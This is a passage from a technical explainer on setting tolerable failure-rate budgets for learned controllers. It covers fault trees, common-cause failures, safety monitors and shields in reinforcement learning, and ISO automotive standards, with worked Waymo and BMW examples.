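In the earlier calculations, every failure to stop comes from the learned policy. But a warehouse robot can also hit someone because its scanner misses them or its brakes fail, so the policy can account for only part of the target failure rate. If a separate safety device catches most of the policy's failures, however, the policy's allowed failure rate can be higher than the target for the whole robot.

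### Sums and products

Engineers use a fault tree to divide a target. This is a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the accident, their rates add. If several failures have to coincide, their probabilities multiply, provided they are independent.

The warehouse robot's scanner, policy and brakes each have to work for it to stop, so their failure rates add up. Suppose the scanner and its safety controller have the PFH values of the Siemens reference design, about 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ together, and the brakes have 2 × 10⁻⁸. The policy gets the rest of the target:

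$$10^{-7}-0.6\times10^{-8}-2\times10^{-8}=7.4\times10^{-8}\ \text{per hour}$$

The learned controller's budget falls from 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per delivery. Splitting the target equally among the contributors, as aviation did for catastrophic conditions, would be simpler but would give the hardware far more than it needs.

Now take a system with a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and add an independent safety monitor that takes over whenever the learned controller is about to do something dangerous. Suppose the monitor fails once in 10,000 demands. An accident requires both to fail, so the controller's limit is

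$$\lambda_c=\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-4}}=10^{-5}\ \text{per hour}$$

With the monitor in place, the controller may need intervention at most once in 100,000 hours. This limit comes from the same low-demand formula, with the controller's failures as the demands. For ten-minute episodes, the budget is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ failures per episode, compared with 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ without the monitor. A controller at its limit would therefore fail about once in 600,000 simulated episodes instead of once in 6 billion.

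### Failures with a common cause

Suppose that 1 percent of the controller's failures also disable the monitor. Dirt on a window in front of both devices' sensors could do this, for example. Let β be this share and q the monitor's own failure probability. The system's failure rate is then

$$\lambda_c\left[\beta+(1-\beta)\,q\right]=10^{-5}\times\left(0.01+0.99\times10^{-4}\right)\approx10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

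This is a hundred times the target. Almost the whole rate now comes from the shared failures, which engineers call common-cause failures, so the rate would stay at 10⁻⁷ even if the monitor never failed on its own.

| Share of controller failures that disable the monitor | System rate with the controller at 10⁻⁵ per hour | Controller rate that would meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
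| 0.01% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

If 1 percent of controller failures also disable the monitor, the monitor relaxes the controller's limit by a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 0.01 percent, the engineer would need about 30,000 controller failures in a row that left the monitor working. A simulator could produce that many, but it would have to model dirt, glare and every other shared cause of failure realistically.

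Two channels can also fail together without sharing any parts. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that some demands are harder than others, so a failure of one channel makes it more likely that the demand is hard and that the other channel will fail too. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel independently fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in a million demands, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

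The figure for the monitor should come from situations in which the controller fails, not from typical ones. If the monitor is also a neural network trained on the same data, both may well fail in the same situations.

The FAA recommends three studies to check whether failures are independent. The first covers equipment installed close together. The second covers outside events, such as bird strikes, fires and burst tires, that could damage several systems at once. The third covers shared errors in specification, design, manufacturing and maintenance.

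### Caps on hidden failures

A product can also meet a target when one of its factors is very poor. For catastrophes that need only a hidden fault and one further failure, the FAA therefore sets two caps like the European ones described earlier:

- The hidden faults that could combine with a given further failure may have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000.
- Once a hidden fault is present, the failures that could complete the catastrophe should have a total rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.

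The circular applies the caps to a fault tree for an airplane with 2.5-hour flights. Seven combinations of failures can cause the catastrophe. The first is the pair of items from the earlier example of latent faults. In this table, A and B are active failures that appear in more than one row, and X and Y are hidden faults that do so:

| | Active failures, per hour | Hidden faults, probability | Probability per flight | Result |
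|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻³ (Y) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Breaks the first cap |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (A) | 10⁻⁵ (X) | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Breaks the second cap |
| 3 | 10⁻⁵ (B) | 10⁻⁵ (X) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Breaks the second cap together with 2 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ (B) | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Meets both |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (A) and 10⁻⁶ | None | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Caps don't apply |
| 6 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | Meets both |
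| 7 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (A) | 4 × 10⁻³ (Y) and 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Caps don't apply |

The total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁹. But three combinations still fail. The first could pass if mechanics checked for fault Y every 250 hours instead of every 1,000. More frequent checks would help the second and third only if done before every flight, because the second cap assumes the hidden fault has already happened. Without preflight checks, the manufacturer has to make failures A and B rarer or add another layer of protection.

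If the monitor's failures are hidden faults, the same caps restrict how a learned controller and its monitor can share a target. A controller that needs intervention 10⁻⁵ times an hour, with a monitor that is out of order one time in 10,000, gives a product of 10⁻⁹ per hour and is right at the second cap. A controller at 10⁻³ per hour with a monitor at one in a million has the same product but breaks the second cap. A controller at 10⁻⁷ per hour with a monitor at one in 100 also has the same product but breaks the first. The second cap also limits the failure rate if the engineer has misjudged the common causes, since the system would fail only about 10⁻⁵ times an hour even with the monitor out of order.

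Aircraft certification also does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. The FAA applies this rule even to structural parts of systems that already meet the rules on metal fatigue. The agency exempts a few cases that other rules cover, such as certain brake failures, where a separate rule limits the effect of a single failure to at most doubling the braking distance. Under the single-failure rule, a sensor fault that both gives the controller wrong data and keeps the monitor from detecting the problem is unacceptable, however rare, if the result is catastrophic.

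According to Littlewood and Rushby, the redundancy in aircraft exists mainly to cope with physical failures. They cite a position paper in which American and European certification experts recommended redundancy for software faults too, because they doubted that careful development alone could give enough confidence in a complex program. That concern applies at least as much to a neural network.

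### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that a system's two channels fail independently. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two channels that can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hardwired and so simple that it may contain no design faults.

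Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
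3. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand})\le p_A\times p_B$$

The second step assumes that the channels' failures coincide completely, so the result holds however strongly they depend on each other.

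In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about the two can be linked. An assessor who sees A fail a test may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate probability C and assume that the system always fails if they are justified:

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand})\le C+(1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

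P_A and P_B are now the assessor's estimates for the case where the shared doubts are unfounded. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces the product P_A P_B to 10⁻⁸, but the bound stays just above 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends 10⁻⁵ as the lowest figure to claim for common-cause faults, so C can make up most of the bound.

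For a controller that works continuously under a monitor, they derive a similar bound on the hourly rate:

$$\text{system failure rate}\le M+F_A P_B$$

M is the rate of failures caused by shared parts such as sensors, F_A is the controller's failure rate, and P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. These terms suit a learned controller, because engineers can measure how often a large neural network fails but can hardly claim it is perfect. The monitor can be a short program that brakes when anything comes within stopping distance, and engineers may be able to prove that it does so correctly.

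Littlewood and Rushby consider P_B values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. At 10⁻⁴, a controller with 10⁻⁵ failures per hour would use up the whole target of 10⁻⁹ and leave nothing for shared parts. At 10⁻³, the controller's limit would be below 10⁻⁶ per hour.

P_B is a degree of belief about one design, not a frequency. Every robot in a fleet runs the same monitor, so either it is perfect and catches every controller failure, or it is flawed and the whole fleet could fail at up to 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the target. The figure of 10⁻⁹ is an average over these two possibilities, and no fleet would actually fail at that rate. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends this work to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

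Even a perfect monitor can be designed to check for the wrong condition. In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays. The roll rates were real, because the airplane had stalled and the pilots were trying to recover. Unnecessary interventions can therefore be dangerous too, and Littlewood and Rushby give them a separate bound. The engineer would need both bounds for the humanoid robot that falls over without power.

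### Why training should count interventions

In reinforcement learning, a monitor that corrects a policy's actions is called a shield or safety filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes its usual parts as a check that measures how safe a state or action is, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that determines when the fallback takes over. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shield uses an action from a proven fallback whenever it cannot verify the policy's action. The system then always stays within its safety limits if it starts in a state the fallback can handle and the shield's model is correct.

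If the warehouse robot trains behind such a shield, even a policy that drives straight at people will almost never hit anyone, because the shield brakes for it. Its collision cost would be near zero, and it would meet its budget. The engineer should instead assign a cost of 1 to each shield intervention. With the target of 10⁻⁹ and a shield that fails once in 10,000 demands, the budget is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ interventions per delivery.

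Some interventions are hard for any policy to avoid. If a worker steps out from behind a shelf once in 1,000 hours and only the shield can stop the robot in time, the demand rate is already 10⁻³ per hour, a hundred times the limit. Either the policy has to slow down near blind corners or the shield has to be better.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, show how strongly a policy can come to rely on a filter. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. The filter looked ahead with a model of the drone and made the smallest correction that kept it within its limits. During training, the policy lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. The team then tested the policies with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250:

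| Weight of the penalty in training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| Trained without filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |

With a light penalty on the size of the filter's corrections, the policy flew well with the filter on but could hardly fly without it. A penalty 100 times heavier removed this difference and barely reduced the return with the filter on. Every policy still broke the limits without the filter, although heavier penalties made this less frequent. The penalty also doesn't count corrections, so a policy could need thousands of tiny ones and lose little reward. But the failure-rate calculation treats each separate call on the filter as a demand.

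Wagener and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a simulated running robot. Larger penalties for interventions made the final policy safer when it ran without its backup, but lowered its return.

### From intervention rates to failure rates

In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) treat interventions by a safety shield as a CMDP cost. The shield calculates every position the robot and nearby obstacles could reach, and lets the robot continue only if it could still brake to a stop without touching anything. They first tried a fixed penalty per intervention on a navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while 0.1 made the policy avoid triggering the shield but do worse at the task. A cost budget removes the need to choose the penalty by hand, because the Lagrange multiplier adjusts it during training.

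They then tested the approach on a simulated robot arm working near a person. An ordinary policy trained behind the shield triggered it in 2.5 percent of steps. Even after extensive tuning, the policy with a cost budget never learned to both do the task well and trigger the shield less often. Two other methods cut the rate to about 0.25 percent. Both check each action before the arm carries it out and, if it might trigger the shield, replace it with a random safe action or a nearby safe one.

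Both rates are far above the limit. At the warehouse robot's 20 steps per second, 2.5 percent is 1,800 interventions an hour. If each demand lasts two seconds, or 40 steps, these make up 45 separate demands. A shield that fails once in 10,000 demands would then fail 4.5 × 10⁻³ times an hour, which is 4.5 million times the target. The lower intervention rate would reduce this only tenfold. The early replacement also uses the same kind of reachability calculation as the shield, so an error in the model of human movement could cause both to fail.

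The shield faces so many demands that it operates in high-demand mode. Its hardware failure rate would therefore have to stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is stricter than SIL 4 requires. Nearly the whole target then falls on the shield, and the learned controller contributes almost nothing to safety.

### Recent guarantees for shielded learning

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy trained and used behind a perfect safety filter earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe on its own. A perfect filter overrides an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. This result seems to make penalties for the filter's interventions unnecessary.

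Two approximate filters were tested with a simulated car on two tasks. The first simulated each proposed action followed by braking, and accepted the action if the car could stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary algorithm. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.

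The theorem doesn't limit how often the filter has to act. A policy that proposes a dangerous action at every step can perform as well as one that proposes the safe action, because the filter turns both into the same movement. This makes no difference if the filter is perfect, but a real filter can fail, and the first policy places a demand on it at every step. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that learn to avoid unnecessary overrides when they train with the filter they will use later. But those robots play a competitive game, where an opponent can exploit the overrides. A delivery robot may have no such incentive unless the engineer adds a cost for overrides.

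Some shields permit a small risk instead of blocking every unsafe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a task where a simulated agent must avoid slipping into lava. Both kept violations low, while an agent without a shield continued to slip even after learning to earn a reasonable reward. These shields remove risky actions before the agent chooses, so there are no overrides to count. An engineer could instead record how often the policy would have chosen a removed action.

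Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, built a shield that enforces a CMDP budget directly. The state includes the remaining budget, and the policy assigns part of it to each action it might take. A second network, the critic, estimates the lowest future cost that is possible after each action. If the policy's plan would exceed the remaining budget on average, the shield mixes in the safest known action with just enough probability to bring the average back down. The expected discounted cost then satisfies

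$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where Δ is the largest error in the critic's estimates.

The method was tested on six simulated tasks with cost budgets of 10 and 5. The cost stayed under budget throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks that involved driving in circles. On the two goal-reaching tasks, the average cost was mostly within the budget of 5, but the variation between runs extended above it, and the policies earned less reward than those trained with CPO.

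At γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows an excess of 200Δ. If the robot's cost is 1 per intervention and its limit is 10⁻⁵ interventions per hour, its discounted budget is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. To keep the possible excess below the budget, the critic's error would have to be less than 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for every state and action, which a neural network is unlikely to achieve.

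## How are risk targets set for learned driving functions?

A shield can provide most of the risk reduction a system's target requires if a simple device can recognise danger. In a self-driving car, recognising danger is the hard part, and neural networks usually do it. The carmaker therefore needs a tolerable failure probability for the networks themselves. The standards for road vehicles don't supply one, so developers have to derive one from how often human drivers crash.

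### Three standards for one car

Suppose the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) may apply, depending on the cause.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems but not their nominal performance, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. Examples of such malfunctions are a broken cable or a crashed processor.

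ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance. It applies, for example, when everything works as designed but the camera can't make out dark clothing at night.

If a trained network missed the pedestrian, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also applies. It covers problems caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in the vehicle's AI elements.

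Under ISO 26262, the developer rates each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether someone can still prevent the harm). Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The lowest risks are rated QM ("quality management") and need no special safety measures.

Unlike a SIL, an ASIL is not derived from a stated tolerable risk. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. They object that the tolerable risk is implicit in the ASIL rating table, and they can reconstruct only its order of magnitude, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D hardware.

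They also explain why ISO 26262 fits perception badly. It calls for developers to fix every error they find, but if a car must locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, enough testing will always turn up a violation. Developers can make violations rarer, but they then have to decide what rate is acceptable, and that decision falls under ISO 21448.

### From benchmark to validation target

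*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the process that ISO 21448 implies. The developer identifies a hazardous behaviour, picks a benchmark to compare it with, and uses that benchmark to derive an acceptance criterion, which states how much residual risk is tolerable. The developer then chooses a test method and works out a validation target, the result that the test must produce to show that the car meets the criterion.

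ISO 21448 lists several rationales for the choice of benchmark:

- At least as good as the existing system (often abbreviated GAMAB, from the French): the new function may not be more dangerous than comparable ones already in use.
- Minimal endogenous mortality: the function may add only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.
- Positive risk balance: the function must cause less harm overall than human drivers do.
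- As low as reasonably practicable: the developer keeps reducing the risk until further reductions would take unreasonable effort.

A mortality limit and a positive risk balance can lead to different numbers. Werling and colleagues put the natural death rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year and allow a twentieth of it, or 10⁻⁵ per year. For someone who drives 400 hours a year, this is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. In their invented motorway statistics, human drivers have 10 fatalities in 10⁹ hours, so a positive risk balance would be 2.5 times stricter. The hourly mortality limit also halves if people use the system for twice as many hours, while a comparison with human drivers doesn't depend on hours of use.

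Betschinske and colleagues follow ISO's example of automatic emergency braking. The hazardous behaviour is braking for an obstacle that isn't there, which may cause the car behind to hit the braking car. The benchmark is human drivers' rear-end collision rate, calculated as the number of these collisions in a year divided by the distance all vehicles drove that year. The acceptance criterion is that false braking must not occur more often than these collisions do per distance driven.

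For a road test, the validation target is a distance without any false braking. If false brakings follow a Poisson process and A is the highest tolerable rate, a system that is worse than A has at most a probability α of getting through the distance

$$\tau=\frac{-\ln\alpha}{A}$$

Suppose human drivers have one rear-end collision per million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that it brakes falsely no more often than that, the car has to drive 3 million miles without braking falsely. If it brakes falsely once, it fails the test. Extending the test until the average looks better would give bad systems extra chances to pass.

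### From human crashes to a budget per episode

Crash data from the robotaxi company Waymo are enough for a complete worked example. According to the trade newsletter EVwire, Waymo's cars drove more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. They had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads, a reduction of 82 percent. Human drivers would therefore have had about 862 injury crashes (707 ÷ 0.82), or 3.9 per million miles.

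CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives weekly figures of 13 fewer injury crashes in some 4 million miles, which imply almost the same rate. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, Waymo states a human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles.

To get from a crash rate to a failure probability, Werling and colleagues use a chain of factors:

$$\lambda_i=\lambda_s\times p_b\times p_c\times p_i$$

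Here λ_i is the rate of injuries from one kind of scenario, and λ_s is how often that scenario occurs. The other factors are the probabilities that the car behaves wrongly in the scenario (p_b), that wrong behaviour leads to a collision (p_c), and that a collision injures someone (p_i). The formula is for brief scenarios. For continuous ones, such as following a truck, the share of driving time spent in the scenario is multiplied by an hourly failure rate instead.

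Take a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The calculation needs several assumptions beyond the crash data:

- The car averages 20 miles an hour.
- It has to be five times safer than a human driver.
- This scenario may use 5 percent of the tolerable risk.
- The scenario occurs once in 20 hours of driving.
- Half of all failures to brake in time end in a collision, since the pedestrian sometimes jumps back.
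- Of those collisions, 80 percent cause some injury and 10 percent a serious one.

| Step | Any injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.9 | 0.22 |
| Human crashes per hour | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tolerable rate per hour, five times safer | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| This scenario's 5 percent, per hour | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Tolerable injury crashes per scenario | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
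| Probability that a failure causes such a crash | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Tolerable failures per scenario | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The car has to meet both limits, so the stricter one applies. It may fail in 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ of these scenarios, or about one in 57,000. Like the budgets for initiating events, this rate can serve as a cost budget, here for an episode that begins when the pedestrian steps out and has a cost of 1 if the car fails to brake in time. If the simulator records collisions instead of late braking, the engineer leaves out the factor of one half and sets the budget at 8.8 × 10⁻⁶.

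The assumed speed matters less than it seems to, because an engineer can count scenarios per mile without knowing it. At 20 miles an hour, a rate of once in 20 hours is the same as once in 400 miles.

The choice of city matters more. Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is 0.43 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. All else being equal, the budget would be 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ in San Francisco and 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ in Phoenix. A positive risk balance permits more failures where human drivers crash more. But pedestrians probably step out more often in San Francisco, and if they do so about four times as often, the two budgets are nearly the same.

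The Waymo comparison also counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the automated car can't prevent. To use the whole tolerable rate for the car's own failures, an engineer would have to remove such crashes from the human benchmark too.

### How much driving would prove it?

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ requires the car to handle about 170,000 of these scenarios without a failure. At one scenario per 400 miles, that takes 68 million miles, or 17 weeks of driving by Waymo's whole fleet. Few developers have a fleet that large, and a failure during the test would mean changing the system and starting again.

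Betschinske and colleagues rated ten approaches to shortening such tests on whether the saving can be calculated, what could make the result invalid, what is still missing before anyone can use the approach, and how much access to the system's internals it requires. They say the ratings are their own judgement, and they don't give an overall figure for the saving.

The simplest approach is to account for the probability that a hazardous behaviour causes an accident. If only one false braking in ten causes a rear-end collision, the tolerable rate of false braking is ten times higher, and the 3 million miles in the braking example fall to 300,000. The pedestrian example used the same step to convert a rate of injury crashes into a rate of failures to brake. The approach needs no access to the software, but the probability may depend on the system. For instance, a car that brakes harder gives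 the driver behind less time to react.

A second approach splits the hazardous behaviour itself into a trigger and a response. A braking system often wrongly predicts a collision without braking, so wrong predictions are more frequent than false braking and easier to count. The rate of false braking is the rate of wrong predictions multiplied by the probability that the system brakes in response to one. If the developer estimates each factor with 97.5 percent confidence, the confidence in their product is at least 95 percent.

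But the second factor also needs data. The team suggests running the new software on recordings from older cars, but the developer would have to show that the recordings lead to the same kinds of wrong predictions, and there is no established method for doing so.

Changing the statistics saves less than one might hope:

- Accepting less confidence shortens any test. Raising it from 63 to 99 percent makes the distance 4.6 times longer. (The paper gives the lower figure as 67 percent, which would make the factor 4.2.) The team could find no publication that argues for a shorter test on these grounds.
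- Sequential testing checks the evidence after every failure and can continue where a fixed test would have to start again. But at 99 percent confidence, its shortest possible test is shorter than the fixed one only if the developer accepts a chance of over 92 percent that a system as good as hoped for will fail.
- A Bayesian test starts from an assumption about the failure rate and updates it with the data. With one common starting assumption, Jeffreys' prior, the distance for 95 percent confidence falls by 36 percent compared with a flat one. The car is no safer for it, and the team recommends the flat assumption unless there is a good reason for another.

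Extreme value analysis looks more promising. It measures how close the car came to an accident in ordinary driving and extrapolates from the nearest misses to the accident rate. In earlier work that the team reviews, the method needed far less driving to produce collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. But the estimates depended heavily on the measure of closeness, and there are no agreed rules for choosing one.

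Estimating total risk from tests in selected scenarios requires knowing how often each scenario occurs and whether the list of scenarios is complete. The team found no accepted threshold for completeness. Many researchers expect scenario testing to replace much of the driving, but the team concludes that none of the approaches can fully replace driving on real roads.

### BMW's route from a scenario to a sensor

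Werling and colleagues describe a framework that avoids most of that driving by testing the parts of the car separately. BMW's system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. The numbers in the paper are examples, not BMW's real ones.

The acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance at three levels of injury, which are light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. At each level, the system's injury rate multiplied by a safety factor must be lower than the human rate. The developers list the hazardous scenarios and give each one a share of the total. They may reallocate these shares later if a scenario turns out to be harder than expected.

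Some scenarios are so rare that the car needs no protection against them. For example, a tree falls into the gap between the car and the one ahead about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never responds, a one-in-ten chance of severe injury means this scenario adds only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe-injury events per hour.

A vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane is different. In the example, this happens once every 50 hours, the car always hits the vehicle if it doesn't react, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario may cause 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the tolerable failure probability is

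$$p_b=\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02\times1\times0.1}=5\times10^{-7}$$

The same scenario gets only ASIL B under ISO 26262. To test the whole car, the developers would have to stage the scenario about 2 million times without a failure, which would be impossible on any test track.

Instead, the car has three detection channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Each channel uses a neural network trained on its own data, and the car makes an emergency stop when at least two of them call for one. Suppose the developers stage the scenario 1,000 times, and the channels miss the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. For n_f misses in n trials, the framework estimates the probability of a miss as

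$$\hat p=\frac{n_f+1}{n+2}$$

This is the posterior mean of the failure probability under a uniform prior, so a channel with no misses gets 1/1,002 instead of zero. The other two channels get 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the channels miss independently, the chance that at least two miss together is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the system as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many.

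Even so, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is 22 times the tolerable probability. To meet that target, three equally good channels would each have to miss in at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters. By the same formula, about 2,450 trials in which no channel misses would support that rate. This per-channel limit is the kind of target a learned component needs, and it is 800 times looser than the figure for the whole car.

Common-cause failures could undo this. Werling and colleagues mention that both radar and lidar have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. If both missed the object for this reason in one encounter out of 100,000, the car would exceed its limit by a factor of 20.

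The framework therefore uses a Bayesian network rather than only multiplying probabilities. The network is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities pointing to it. For each scenario, experts list everything that could affect the sensors, and experiments show which factors matter. The developers then build the network, using fleet data for the traffic distributions and track tests for the sensor distributions.

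A program draws random cases from this network. Each case has a speed, a position for the stopped vehicle, and the distance at which each channel detects it. Braking starts at the second-longest of the three distances because two channels have to agree. If there is a collision, the program calculates the impact speed and looks up the probability of injury at that speed. The average over all cases is the injury probability for the scenario.

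In the paper's example, 100,000 simulated cases give a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The limit for the whole car is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so this one scenario carries about seven times the total allowed risk. In the simulations, the main problem is the car's speed. Since vehicles tend to stop between lanes when the next lane is congested, the developers limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in that lane. This rule reduces the risk without changing the networks.

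### The step that ISO/PAS 8800 takes for granted

Werling and colleagues built this framework partly because they could not find a method in the standards for breaking a vehicle-level criterion down into performance requirements for components. ISO 21448 suggests doing this, but they find it vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 starts from error rates and other target metrics already assigned to the AI component, but developers of highly automated cars don't have these metrics.

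The criticism seems fair, because most of the work is in the breakdown. The limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per channel depended on how often vehicles block the lane, how often collisions are fatal, how many channels there are and whether they fail together. The people who train the camera network don't know any of these things from their own data. A company that skipped the breakdown could follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still train the network to an arbitrary target.

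A component can also be left out of the analysis before anyone sets a target for it. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a case from the chipmaker Qualcomm. A feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that a machine-learning perception system judges suitable. If the system wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering.

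Under ISO 26262, the team rated this event QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their separate ISO 21448 analysis found that the same event could cause severe injury and wasn't always easy to control, so it needed an acceptance criterion. The team argues that developers should apply all three standards to AI components together, because an engineer who reads QM as "harmless" would never do the second analysis. They propose that the car use several different sensing methods to confirm that it is on a permitted road.

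The example shows that the gap exists but not how large it is, because the team assumes that the risk is above the limit without calculating how often the perception system misjudges a road. The QM rating also depends on the situation being rare. In the ASIL table that the paper reproduces, the team's ratings for severity and controllability would otherwise give ASIL A or B.

### Drafts and missing numbers

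All three documents are under revision. A draft of ISO 26262 Part 8, on supporting processes, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The second edition of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists it as having been a working draft since July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and registered the first parts of a full international standard in October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. The published scope doesn't mention how to break down a criterion for the vehicle.

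No developer appears to have published a real failure-rate target for a learned component in a production car. BMW's paper describes the method but gives only example numbers. Waymo publishes results for whole cars, and its website reports 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82 percent. A car's crash rate doesn't show how often its pedestrian detector is allowed to fail, because other parts of the car may make up for the detector's mistakes.

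Research on learned driving has come close to providing the missing number. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests planners that use a single neural network to turn images and language into driving decisions. It sorts their errors into six severity bands and sets two limits for each scenario: the amount of sensor noise the planner must tolerate, and the highest acceptable probability, π*, of an error in the two worst bands. A single noise limit for all six scenarios was too cautious for four of them.

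The second limit works like a cost budget for one scenario, but deriving π* from a target level of risk to society is "out of scope" for the paper. A developer could derive π* by the same steps as the pedestrian budget, after estimating how often an error in the two worst bands injures someone.

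## How far are research benchmarks from these targets?

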